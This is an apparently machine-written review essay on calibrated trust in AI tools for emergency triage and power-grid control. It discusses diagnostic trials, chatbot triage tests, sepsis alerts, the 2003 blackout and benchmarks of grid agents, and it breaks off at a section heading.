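An early randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in 2024 found little benefit from giving doctors a language model. Fifty physicians worked through diagnostic cases with conventional resources, and some also had GPT-4. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review published in October 2026, the median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without, an adjusted difference of 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8). The trial also found that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who used only conventional resources.

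The trial did not show that the doctors had good advice and ignored it. The comparison with GPT-4 alone was exploratory, and the doctors may have asked less useful questions than the researchers did. If so, they never saw the advice that scored higher.

In the same year, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) likewise describes outperforming both as a difficult goal that experiments often fail to reach. A combination can fall short of this goal and still do much better than the person alone, as in the illustration, where the pair reaches 91.8%, the system 92% and the person 85%.

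Later trials have often found larger benefits, though they tested different tasks and people. When 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a much bigger gain among 68 students, who diagnosed 77.5% of cases correctly with a language model and 32.4% without. In one case, an uncommon inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with the model and none of the others were right.

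*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 physicians and found that experience made a similar difference. A language model's list of ten possible diagnoses significantly helped the less experienced doctors but not the specialists. When the list did not contain the right diagnosis, doctors often failed to improve, and some got worse. People who know little about a subject make the most errors that a system could prevent, but they also struggle to notice when the system is wrong.

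The strongest test with real patients found no clear effect on their health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial of 9,691 patients at 16 primary care facilities in Kenya, where 103 clinical officers used electronic records with or without a language model's help. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the result was also compatible with a small increase. An independent review of adverse events found no sign that the AI had made care less safe. Because treatment failed for so few patients in either group, even a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit or a rare harm.

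Records from routine use can be even larger and still not show whether following the system helps or harms. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual consultations in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84% of the time. The clinicians saw the list before they chose, so their agreement could reflect good advice, deference or both.

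### When the system is better than the person

Over-trust may seem to matter little when a system makes fewer errors than the people who use it. More trust leads people to follow more wrong outputs, but also more right ones, which are far more common. The argument gets stronger as systems improve. If the system in the illustration were right 99% of the time and the person's rates of following right and wrong outputs stayed the same, their checks would catch 20 errors per 10,000 decisions and introduce 198.

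Under-reliance is the best evidence for this argument. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* describes an experiment in which clinicians assessed ear images before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. Their final diagnosis was right in 96% of the 395 cases where they accepted the AI's advice, and in 32% of the 104 where they rejected it. The clinicians were clearly poor at judging when the AI was wrong, although it may also have been wrong in some of the other 68%, because an ear image has more than two possible diagnoses.

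Overall, the clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. They made about eight corrections for each new error, compared with fewer than three in the illustration. In 33 of the 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's first answer, so its advice can explain at most 13 of the new errors.

In two other experiments, people also lost accuracy by rejecting correct suggestions. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, suggestions from an invented AI raised the accuracy of primary care physicians and medical students from 64% to 75%. The suggestions were right for 18 of the 21 images, so accepting all of them would have given 86%. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors assessed Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can precede cancer. They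 rejected a correct suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases, while correct suggestions led them to fix an initial mistake in about 8%. An organisation that warned its staff only about over-trust could increase these substantial losses.

Still, a system can be more accurate than people on average and less accurate in some cases. In the illustration, an accuracy of 92% could mean 95% for nine patients in ten and 65% for the rest. If a nurse is right 85% of the time for both groups, always following the system raises accuracy by 10 points for the larger group and lowers it by 20 points for the smaller one. Following the system for the larger group and the nurse for the smaller one would give 94% overall, better than either alone. But the nurse would need to know which patients belong to the smaller group, and she can't learn that from an overall accuracy figure.

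Such unevenness is common in medical AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) cites studies in which chest X-ray systems missed disease more often in underserved populations. It also describes wrist X-ray software, trained on patients of mixed ages, that failed badly on children, whose bones still have growth plates. Most radiology algorithms tested on data from outside their original setting did somewhat worse there. In the study of blood diseases, Yu and colleagues found that the best of seven models listed the right diagnosis in 70% of cases overall, but all seven did poorly on four of the nine diseases. The patient records for those four had fewer terms that point to a diagnosis.

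Some errors also do more harm than others. Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025) describes research on models that predict whether a hospital patient will die, some of which failed to recognise about 66% of injuries that could lead to death. Because harm varies this much, the human check in the illustration may be worthwhile even though it adds 24 errors overall. The check catches 160 wrong outputs and rejects 184 right ones, so it does more good than harm if the average error it catches is over 15% more harmful than the average error it introduces. In triage the difference could be far greater, because sending home a patient with a heart attack is much worse than examining a healthy one.

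This supports having a human check only if people catch the dangerous errors, which are the missed cases. They may mostly catch false alarms, because those are easier to notice. A check like that could do more harm than good, even when it slightly improves accuracy.

The argument for deference also assumes that someone has shown that the system does the task better than people. Grid operators can show this for demand forecasts, but employers cannot fully show it for hiring because they don't see how the applicants they reject would have performed.

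## How over-trust works in clinical triage

In clinical triage, patients may over-trust a chatbot's advice on whether to seek care, and nurses may over-trust an urgency level suggested by AI. This can lead to under-triage, where a patient gets a lower urgency level than their condition requires, or over-triage, where they get a higher one. Under-triage is more dangerous because it delays treatment. Over-triage mostly wastes time and money, but in a full emergency department, giving one patient a bed they don't need makes another wait longer.

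### When a patient asks a chatbot

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service whose advice includes how urgently to see a doctor. Two days later a team led from Mount Sinai in New York began the tests reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each with one version that gave only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood results. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the right urgency for each of these 60 vignettes. The team gave the chatbot each vignette under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played the symptoms down, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance, which produced 960 responses.

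One vignette described a 36-year-old with asthma who had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times without full relief. The physicians judged that the patient should go to the emergency department immediately, but in 28 of 32 responses, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In some of its explanations, it mentioned a warning sign in the blood results but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

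A patient who trusts that answer may go to bed. If their airways keep narrowing overnight, treatment starts after an ambulance call in the early morning instead of that evening. This can happen even to a careful patient. Someone who doesn't know what a dangerous asthma attack looks like has trusted the chatbot too much, but has not over-relied on it in the narrow sense, because they could not have recognised the error. A patient whose doctor has told them when to go to hospital might have recognised it, much like the Swiss man with double vision.

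Press accounts of the test differ on two of its main figures. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* gives 35% and 48% as the failure rates for non-urgent cases and emergencies. The doctors' magazine Pulse reports the 35% as the share of non-urgent cases that the chatbot got right. The abstract of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* is easy to misread because it lists both numbers directly after mentioning dangerous failures. A table in the paper's supplement, covering the 30 vignettes with a single right answer, shows that both are accuracy rates, so the failure rates are higher than TechTarget reported.

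| Right urgency | Vignettes | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Most of the over-triage of mild cases was harmless, since the chatbot sent none of those patients to an emergency department. Over-triage was far more common when the message contained no test results. The chatbot advised a patient with a sore throat and a slight fever to see a doctor in 13 of 16 responses, but in none when the message included a negative strep test. People at home seldom have such results, so they would probably be over-triaged at the higher rate.

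The 52% under-triage rate for emergencies comes from only four vignettes, which describe two illnesses. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses. The other five concern diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can kill within days, and all five occurred when the chatbot had laboratory results. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 of those responses right. Across all the emergencies, 33 of 192 responses were under-triaged, or 17%.

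Neither 52% nor 17% estimates how often the chatbot fails people in real emergencies, because the researchers chose the mix of illnesses. The real rate may be higher than 17%. Somebody with sudden, crushing chest pain is likely to call an ambulance, whereas somebody whose asthma is slowly getting worse might be unsure what to do and ask a chatbot. If so, the emergencies people ask about would tend to be the kind the chatbot handled badly.

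Another widely reported figure is the odds ratio of 11.7 for a change in triage level when relatives or friends played the symptoms down. It applies only to borderline vignettes, where the physicians accepted either of two adjacent levels. In these vignettes, the reassuring remark raised the share of responses that changed level from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240). Those counts alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that compares responses to the same case. Of the 32 changes, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In vignettes with one right answer, the remark had no clear effect on under-triage.

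A relative's opinion can change the chatbot's advice in a borderline case, but the test found no evidence that it often leads the chatbot to tell an emergency patient to wait. It could still make the patient trust the advice too much. If a woman tells the chatbot that her husband thinks her symptoms are nothing, she may treat its answer as a second opinion when it partly repeats his.

The chatbot also gave users little help in judging when to trust it. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked it to state its confidence each time, and told the paper's reviewers that it averaged 79% when the answer was right and 76% when it was wrong. The gap disappeared once they allowed for some vignettes being harder than others. In the vignettes about suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis line appeared for only 4 of 14. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms,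 but in none when the message also included normal blood results. A worried relative who has seen the banner before could take its absence as a sign that the danger is lower.

### The dispute over the test

OpenAI replied, according to Pulse, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continually updates the model. Some of the paper's reviewers had similar doubts. The researchers told the chatbot to answer with one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. One reviewer did not find the prompts representative of what a patient would write, and pointed out that changing the patient's race or sex barely altered the answers, so the 960 responses amounted to far fewer than 960 separate tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that tidy, complete messages probably made the test easier than real use.

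In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) at Macquarie University tested whether the format mattered. They gave the same 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health itself. With the original prompt, the six models' answers were acceptable 82% of the time, close to ChatGPT Health's 80% on the same versions. But the models' results on the four emergency vignettes changed a great deal with the format.

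| The same four emergency vignettes | Under-triage |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, all 16 conditions | 52% |
| ChatGPT Health, basic version only | 25% (1 of 4) |
| Six models, original prompt, one letter | 17% |
| Six models, original wording, free answer | 35% |
| Six models, a patient's wording, free answer | 50% |
| Six models, a patient's wording, one letter | 21% |

In every case of under-triage among the free answers, graders classed the advice as "within 24–48 hours". For ketoacidosis, a typical answer told the patient to check their ketones now, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the reading was high or they could not take one. The graders were language models and scored only the main recommendation. A clinician who audited a sample rated 20 of 23 answers as safe, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues warn against treating this small sample as proof of safety.

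The clinician also doubted that the asthma patient needed to go to an emergency department immediately. Ramaswamy and colleagues maintain that no experienced clinician would delay these cases. Much of the 52% figure depends on who is right, and guidelines have not settled the question.

Conditional advice is medically reasonable, but it leaves the final decision to the patient. A patient with a ketone meter and a nearby clinic can follow it well, while one who is alone on a Saturday night may remember only "be seen today". In 60% of the free answers, the advice to escalate depended on information the model did not have, and 37% included a question for the patient. A test that ends after one message can't show whether the patient would have answered, or how the advice would then have changed.

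The Macquarie team also overstated the findings of its retest at first. In a smaller first experiment, natural wording raised accuracy by 6.4 points, and the team concluded that format rather than capability caused the failures. When they repeated the work with the original vignettes, natural wording with a free answer lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, and they withdrew the general claim. The results still support the narrower conclusion that a single under-triage rate means little unless one knows the wording, the form of the answer and the scoring method.

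Results also vary between chatbots. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on respiratory questions, where ChatGPT Health did worst. In high-risk scenarios, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 responses (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 (16%) and Grok 4.1 in 11 (22%). Few patients would know that learning to trust one chatbot gives them little reason to trust another as much.

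### What patients do with the answer

All of these tests measured outputs and did not observe anyone deciding whether to go to hospital, so they can't show how much over-trust there is. The best evidence on behaviour comes from the randomised study by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, mentioned earlier. About 1,300 members of the British public worked through medical scenarios, either with one of three language models or, in a control group, with whatever they would normally use. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time and the right next step 56% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in only about a third of cases, and only 43% chose the right next step. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

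This failure differs from the asthma patient's. The models contained the relevant knowledge, but it did not reach the participants, partly because they left out details. One did not mention that a headache was the worst of their life. Some of the failure came from poor communication and some from under-reliance on good advice. The models are now old, and the participants were not ill. A frightened person might describe their symptoms in more detail or in less.

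According to a reviewer of the ChatGPT Health paper, a 2025 experiment by Shekar and colleagues found that people were equally likely to follow a language model's medical advice whatever its quality. If people act on good and bad answers alike, their trust cannot be calibrated, even if it is about right on average.

Real users of older symptom checkers have followed advice less often than such experiments suggest. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, includes a study in which 53% of patients the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. They may have ignored good advice, recognised bad advice or gone somewhere else. In another study, 60% of users a tool had over-triaged intended to follow its advice.

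Across the reviewed studies, 2% to 17.2% of assessments were under-triaged, though the lowest figure may reflect a stricter definition of under-triage. No study reported a serious adverse event attributed to AI triage. This is only mildly reassuring, because a patient who stays at home and gets worse will not appear in a study unless somebody follows them up.

Even a low rate of harm could affect many people. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure of more than 40 million people a day asking ChatGPT about health. That figure covers ChatGPT as a whole, not ChatGPT Health alone, and most of the questions are unlikely to concern an emergency. Estimating the number of delayed treatments from it would require knowing how many questions do concern an emergency, how often the answers are wrong, and how often a wrong answer leads someone to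 stay at home who would otherwise have gone to hospital.

### When a nurse sees a suggested level

A wrong triage level suggested by software delays care indirectly, through the nurse who accepts it. Suppose a woman who is having a heart attack comes to an emergency department with nausea and an aching jaw. The software suggests level 3 on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. On a quiet morning the nurse would have asked two more questions and entered a 2, but twelve people are waiting, so she accepts the 3.

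That number puts the woman behind other patients and makes an early recheck less likely. The doctor choosing the next patient sees a 3 and cannot tell whether the nurse reached it herself or accepted the AI's suggestion. The heart tracing that would have revealed the problem happens two hours late. Several people had a chance to correct the error, but each assumed someone else had thought the number through.

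Nurses also make many such errors without any AI. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which about 33% of the most urgent cases (levels 1 and 2) were assigned the wrong level. HealthDay's *Over-, Undertriage in ED Common for Children With Behavioral Health Symptoms* (2026) reports that staff at 15 US emergency departments over-triaged 57.1% of 74,564 visits by children with behavioural symptoms, under-triaged 8.5% and triaged only 34.4% correctly.

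Unaided accuracy is so low that even a moderately good system could help a great deal, though a poor one could still do harm. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared triage ratings from nurses and two chatbots with physicians' ratings of the same children. Nurses agreed with the physicians on 53.1% of patients, ChatGPT 4o on 76.1% and Grok 3 on 47.0%. By this standard, nurses would have done much better if they had always followed ChatGPT 4o, and worse if they had always followed Grok 3. Both models are now out of date, and the physicians' ratings are also opinions, but the comparison shows why "trust AI less" is poor general advice.

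Evidence from a working department is also favourable. In *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Xi (2026) reports that when Taylor and colleagues evaluated an AI triage tool in use, nurses identified patients who needed critical care more accurately with it, and flow times through the department fell. This result deserves more weight than a high score on written vignettes because the nurses were triaging real patients.

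Average accuracy can improve even when a system introduces new errors, as in the earlier illustration. To find those errors, a hospital needs to know how often nurses override wrong suggestions and how often they override right ones. Shorter flow times are also ambiguous, because a department speeds up when nurses prioritise better or when they stop asking the extra two questions.

Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage and pooled four studies of models that predicted which adults would need critical care or deteriorate. The models' average AUC was 0.874, meaning that if a model compared one patient who deteriorated with one who did not, it would assign the higher risk to the patient who deteriorated about 87% of the time. The number of patients the system would miss depends on the threshold for escalating a patient, which cannot be determined from the AUC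 alone.

Ashour and El-Banna modelled AI-assisted triage under various assumed thresholds and rates of critical illness. In their scenarios, it led to 12–38 fewer missed critical cases and 45–120 more false escalations per 10,000 visits. If the low ends of these ranges go together, and so do the high ends, there are three or four needless escalations for each extra critical case found. Most people would accept that if a bed is free. In a crowded department, some of those escalations would delay another seriously ill patient, and the scenarios would then overstate the gain. Ashour and El-Banna describe the modelling as exploratory, and the numbers are projections rather than results from any hospital.

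As with other automated warnings, false escalations can also lead nurses to discount the system's high levels while still accepting its low ones. They would then overlook some of the extra critical cases the system finds and still miss the ones it misses. The modelling does not include this effect, and its size is unknown.

### When the nurse and the system share a bias

A human check works best when the person and the system make different mistakes. *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), a study from UT Southwestern in Dallas, gives reason to doubt that they do in triage. The researchers took emergency records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Massachusetts, and paired patients who had looked about equally ill on arrival. They asked three open-source language models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate. With neutral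 records, the models did much better than chance.

The researchers then added stigmatising details, such as "17 visits in the past 12 months" where a neutral record might say "established patient with multiple chronic conditions". Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that a frequent-visitor label shifted the model's choice away from the patient who later deteriorated in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising wording caused more harmful shifts than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

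These are the highest rates among several models and two sets of records, and results varied widely between models. The models also chose between two patients instead of ranking a waiting room, and no nurse saw their answers. Still, the study has the strength of comparing the models' answers with what later happened to the patients, where many studies of bias use a doctor's opinion.

The same label also affects the nurse. Staff often take patients known as "frequent flyers" less seriously, and in many cases a nurse or doctor wrote the words that the model reads. When the screen suggests a low urgency level, it matches her own first impression, and she may feel that two independent judgements agree. In the earlier illustration, the person alone would have been right in 70% of the cases the system got wrong. If the same label misleads both her and the system, that share is lower for these patients,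 so her check protects them least. Overrides would not reveal the problem, because she would see no reason to override the suggestion.

### Stated and local performance

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how far a vendor's accuracy figure can be from local performance. Staff use its alerts to decide whom to see next, much as they would use a triage tool, although it does not sort arriving patients.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. When Wong and colleagues tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2021, they measured 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The model raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays, yet of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 whom doctors had not already given timely antibiotics. An alert can make the most difference for these patients.

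In 2022 Epic overhauled the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. According to the health news site STAT, the company also made the model depend less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. The order was a poor input for an early warning, because a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. An alert based partly on the order would seem to confirm that suspicion while adding little to it, and would give the doctor another reason to trust the next alert.

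## How over-trust works in power grid operation

A mistake in a power grid's control room can cut power to a whole region, whereas a wrong triage level usually harms one patient. Over-trust could contribute to such a mistake in two main ways. Operators may keep too little spare generation because they trust a demand forecast that is too low, or they may miss a failing line because they rely on an alarm tool that doesn't flag it. Language-model assistants could add another risk by giving a convincing explanation of a plan that would overload the grid.

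### What a control room does

Operators must keep supply and demand equal because storing large amounts of electricity is too expensive, as the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains. Batteries have eased this constraint since 2004 but have not removed it. North American grids run on alternating current at 60 cycles per second, and this frequency drops when generation falls short of demand. If it drops far enough, automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid.

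Operators must also make sure the grid could survive the loss of any one component, a rule called N-1. They cannot steer electricity down a chosen line, because it spreads over every available path. When a line fails, its load immediately moves to the others. An overloaded line heats up, stretches and sags, and may touch a tree and fail as well.

Suppose two identical lines supply a city, each able to carry up to 100 megawatts (MW). The city draws 120 MW, so each line carries 60. Both are well within their limits, but if one fails, the other has to carry all 120. The grid therefore breaks the N-1 rule even though everything still works. The operators should fix this immediately, for example by starting a power station inside the city. Under the rules in force in 2003, operators had at most 30 minutes after a real failure to make the grid ready for the next one.

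### Where AI enters, and which uses are live

Forecasting is the best-established use of AI in grid operation. Power companies have used neural networks to predict demand since the 1990s, and operators now also need forecasts of wind and solar output. AI can also sort alarms so that operators see the urgent ones first. A large grid has thousands of possible failures, and in contingency screening, AI can pick out the ones that most need a full calculation. Language-model assistants could answer operators' questions, run engineering software or recommend actions.

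The spread of the newer uses is harder to establish. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, lists applications in both planning and operations. It says that decision support based on machine learning can give ERCOT's operators insights and recommendations in real time, but that doesn't show that operators are using it.

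In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in the systems that control physical equipment. The agencies say that organisations typically use predictive models close to the equipment and language models on the business side. Their list of examples mixes established uses with potential ones, so it does not show how many control rooms rely on machine learning to sort alarms or screen contingencies.

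Language-model agents can call software tools and act on the results. Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, calls work on them in power systems "almost entirely experimental rather than deployed". For grid operators in 2026, over-trust in forecasts is therefore a practical concern, while over-trust in a language model's advice is mainly a future risk.

### A forecast that runs low

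When a demand forecast is too low, the extra demand uses up the reserve, the spare generation that operators keep for breakdowns. Suppose a forecast puts tomorrow's peak demand at 10,000 MW. The operators schedule 10,600 MW of generation, which leaves 600 MW spare in case their largest power station, which supplies 500 MW, breaks down. If demand turns out 3% higher, at 10,300 MW, the reserve shrinks to 300 MW. Customers notice nothing, but if the 500 MW station then fails, the grid is 200 MW short and the operators have to find emergency power or disconnect customers.

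An operator could over-trust this forecast for years if they judged it by whether customers lost power. Suppose the forecast is this low on 8% of days and the station fails on 1% of days. If the two are unrelated, both happen on 0.08% of days, or about once in three and a half years. An operator who compared each forecast with actual demand would find about 29 such errors a year.

Operators can make that comparison the next day, so over-trust is more likely to persist in unusual conditions. A forecast can be accurate on average and still underestimate demand on the hottest evenings, which are too rare to affect the average much. Extreme heat can also make power stations break down more often, so breakdowns and low forecasts may coincide more often than the illustration suggests. Neighbouring grids may not have power to spare, especially if they rely on the same faulty forecast.

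Forecasts can also err in the same direction for several days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force charted demand forecasts that were below actual demand from 11 August 2003 to 14 August, the day of the blackout. However, it did not list these forecasts among the blackout's main causes.

Trusting a good forecast too little also costs money. An operator who added another 500 MW of reserve every day would be safe on the 29 bad days but would pay for unnecessary generation on the other 336. It is better to calibrate trust by adding reserve in the conditions where the forecast has been poor.

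### An alarm tool that stays silent

Operators cannot watch every reading from a large grid, so they depend on alarms to notice changes. If the alarms fail silently, a grid in trouble looks the same as a healthy one, and operators can make an omission error without ignoring any warning.

This happened before the blackout of 14 August 2003, although the software that failed was not AI. The blackout hit an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and parts of the United States had no power for four days. It started in northern Ohio, in the part of the grid run by FirstEnergy. The Task Force reconstructed the afternoon from computer records, phone transcripts and interviews.

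| Time | What happened | What reached FirstEnergy's operators |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly after 14:14 | The alarm software stopped working | No further alarms |
| 14:27 | A major line tripped and reconnected | No alarm, but a neighbouring power company phoned about it at 14:32 |
| 14:41 | The main computer running the alarms failed and paged an IT engineer | No word from the IT staff |
| 14:54 | The backup computer failed and sent another page | No word from the IT staff |
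| 15:05 | The first of three major lines failed | No alarm |
| 15:08 | IT staff restarted the main computer, but the alarms stayed frozen | No question from the IT staff about whether alarms were working |
| After 15:42 | Operators and IT staff discussed a full restart | They decided against it because the grid was already in a precarious state |
| Shortly after 16:00 | The blackout began | |

For over an hour, nobody in FirstEnergy's control room understood that the computers were failing. The alarm software had stopped, and the system had no separate alarm to warn the operators of this. Because they received no alarms, they continued to believe that the grid was in satisfactory condition.

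They had other clues. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59. Charts on the control room wall kept scrolling, but their pens drew flat lines because no new data were arriving. Investigators found no sign that anyone noticed the flat lines. Staff at other organisations phoned to report failing lines, but FirstEnergy's operators relied on their own outdated information and discounted some of these reports. Their trust in the system led them to reject correct information as well as miss warnings.

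The IT staff also trusted a computer too much. After the restart at 15:08, diagnostic software showed every expected process running, so they concluded that they had fixed the problem. A phone call to the control room would have shown that they had not. The readings were still arriving and mostly valid, so if the operators had known that the alarms were dead, they could have checked the grid screen by screen, though slowly.

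The alarm failure was only part of the cause. FirstEnergy had failed to understand how vulnerable the Cleveland-Akron area was to voltage collapse. It had also let trees grow too close to its lines, which caused the three major lines to fail. The regional organisations that should have helped diagnose the trouble could not do so effectively, partly because one of them, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), lacked live data from an important line. Working alarms would have given FirstEnergy's operators a chance to respond, but might not have prevented the blackout.

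An AI tool that sorts alarms could cause a similar silence without breaking down. Suppose the 1,000 cases in the earlier illustration are alarms during a storm. The tool puts the 140 it flags on the main screen and the other 860, including 5 of the 50 serious ones, in a log. One of those five is for a failed line. The operator works through the manageable list on the screen and assumes that the log contains nothing urgent. The grid no longer meets the N-1 rule, but nobody starts the work to bring it back into compliance.

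A simple monitor can detect that alarm software has stopped, but it would show this tool as healthy because the tool is still running and producing alarms. To find the missed alarm, somebody would have to check a sample of the log or compare the tool's list with an independent calculation of the state of the grid. The tool may still be worth having, because without it the operator would face all 1,000 alarms at once and might miss more than five serious ones.

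### Warnings about operators' reliance

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, addressed over-trust in a November 2024 white paper. Its concerns include automation bias, operators approving recommendations out of habit, and operators losing awareness of the state of the grid.

These problems can make each other worse. Suppose a tool recommends changes to power stations' output, and after a hundred sensible recommendations an operator approves new ones at a glance. Previously, they had to study the flows on the main lines to decide what to do, which kept them aware of which lines were close to their limits. Once they only approve recommendations, they lose that knowledge, so they have less to judge the next recommendation against and can easily miss a wrong one.

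CISA and its partner agencies list a similar risk under the name "AI dependency". They warn that operators who rely too much on AI may miss critical safety information when the AI misses it, and may lose the skills to run equipment manually. In a separate entry, they warn that false alarms from AI can distract operators and lead to further errors. Reducing false alarms can increase missed cases, and the reverse, so an organisation that reduces one of these risks can make the other worse.

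The agencies' table of risks links AI dependency only to the guidance on educating staff, while it links several other risks, including false alarms, to the guidance on monitoring and oversight as well. Education alone is unlikely to be enough, since flawed advice still misled the physicians trained in AI in the Pakistani trial. Grid operators may be better at resisting wrong advice because they work with physical limits that software can calculate, but there seems to be no comparable trial of them.

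Both documents are expert warnings about what could happen. They are good reasons to look for over-reliance in control rooms, but they do not show how common it is.

### Tests of language-model agents

In June 2026, Trashchenkov tested AI agents on 41 types of task that a grid engineer might be asked to trust them with, such as calculating short-circuit current, scheduling a battery and restoring supply after a fault. A program recalculated each answer and checked it against physical and operating limits. An answer that broke any limit scored zero, however good the explanation.

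The strongest agents passed almost every task. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, stayed within the limits on 40 of the 41 published tasks and on all 41 new versions of them. The agent from the coding company Cursor, running its Composer 2.5 model, had the same pass rates. A free version of DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 39 of the published tasks and 40 of the new versions. All three failed the same published task, on scheduling energy storage, in the same way.

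Four other models that engineers might choose for reasons such as cost or privacy did worse on the published tasks. Their average scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 out of 1 with one agent program and from 0.44 to 0.85 with another. One model, GLM-4.6, scored 0.78 with the first and 0.44 with the second. An engineer who learned to trust a model in one program would therefore have weak grounds for trusting it in another.

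All these tasks were small and self-contained, with only a few connection points in each network, and each agent attempted each task once. They tested whether an agent could apply a known method to an already defined problem, but in a control room, deciding which problem to examine can be harder than applying the method.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested that ability by asking agents to find the most dangerous pairs of line failures. The test grid had 39 connection points and 46 lines and similar links, giving 1,035 possible pairs. An agent could run a full calculation for only 80 pairs and then had to report the 20 worst. The researchers repeated the test on eight versions of the grid with slightly different demand and generation.

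| Method | Average share of the 20 worst pairs found and reported |
|---|---|
| Simple rule: check the most heavily loaded lines first | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R 35B | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 1% |

GPT-5.5 found six of the 20 worst pairs on average, while a simple rule that needs no AI found about ten. GPT-5.5's results also varied widely between versions of the grid. It did better at finding a single very bad pair. The worst pair it found was on average 96% as severe as the worst possible pair, though the simple rule found the worst pair every time.

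The same model therefore scored almost perfectly on defined calculations but missed most of the worst cases in an open search. The software around the model differed between the two tests, and newer models may do better. Still, an engineer who had watched an agent solve dozens of textbook problems might reasonably expect it to be just as good at finding the dangers on a grid, and could come to over-trust it as a result.

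Checking the agent's report might not correct that impression. GPT-5.5 had run a full calculation for every pair it reported, so an engineer who repeated those calculations would find no errors. The 14 missing pairs would not appear in the report. An engineer who assumed that unlisted pairs were safe would reach what Mylonas and colleagues call a "false-safe" conclusion, treating a dangerous case as secure without a calculation to support it.

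The test involved two failures at once, which is harder than the single failure covered by the usual N-1 rule. But it was simpler than real operation because its calculations left out voltage, which was central to the 2003 blackout. The results are stronger evidence that agents can miss dangerous cases than of how many they would miss on a real grid.

### Why a good explanation can hide a broken limit

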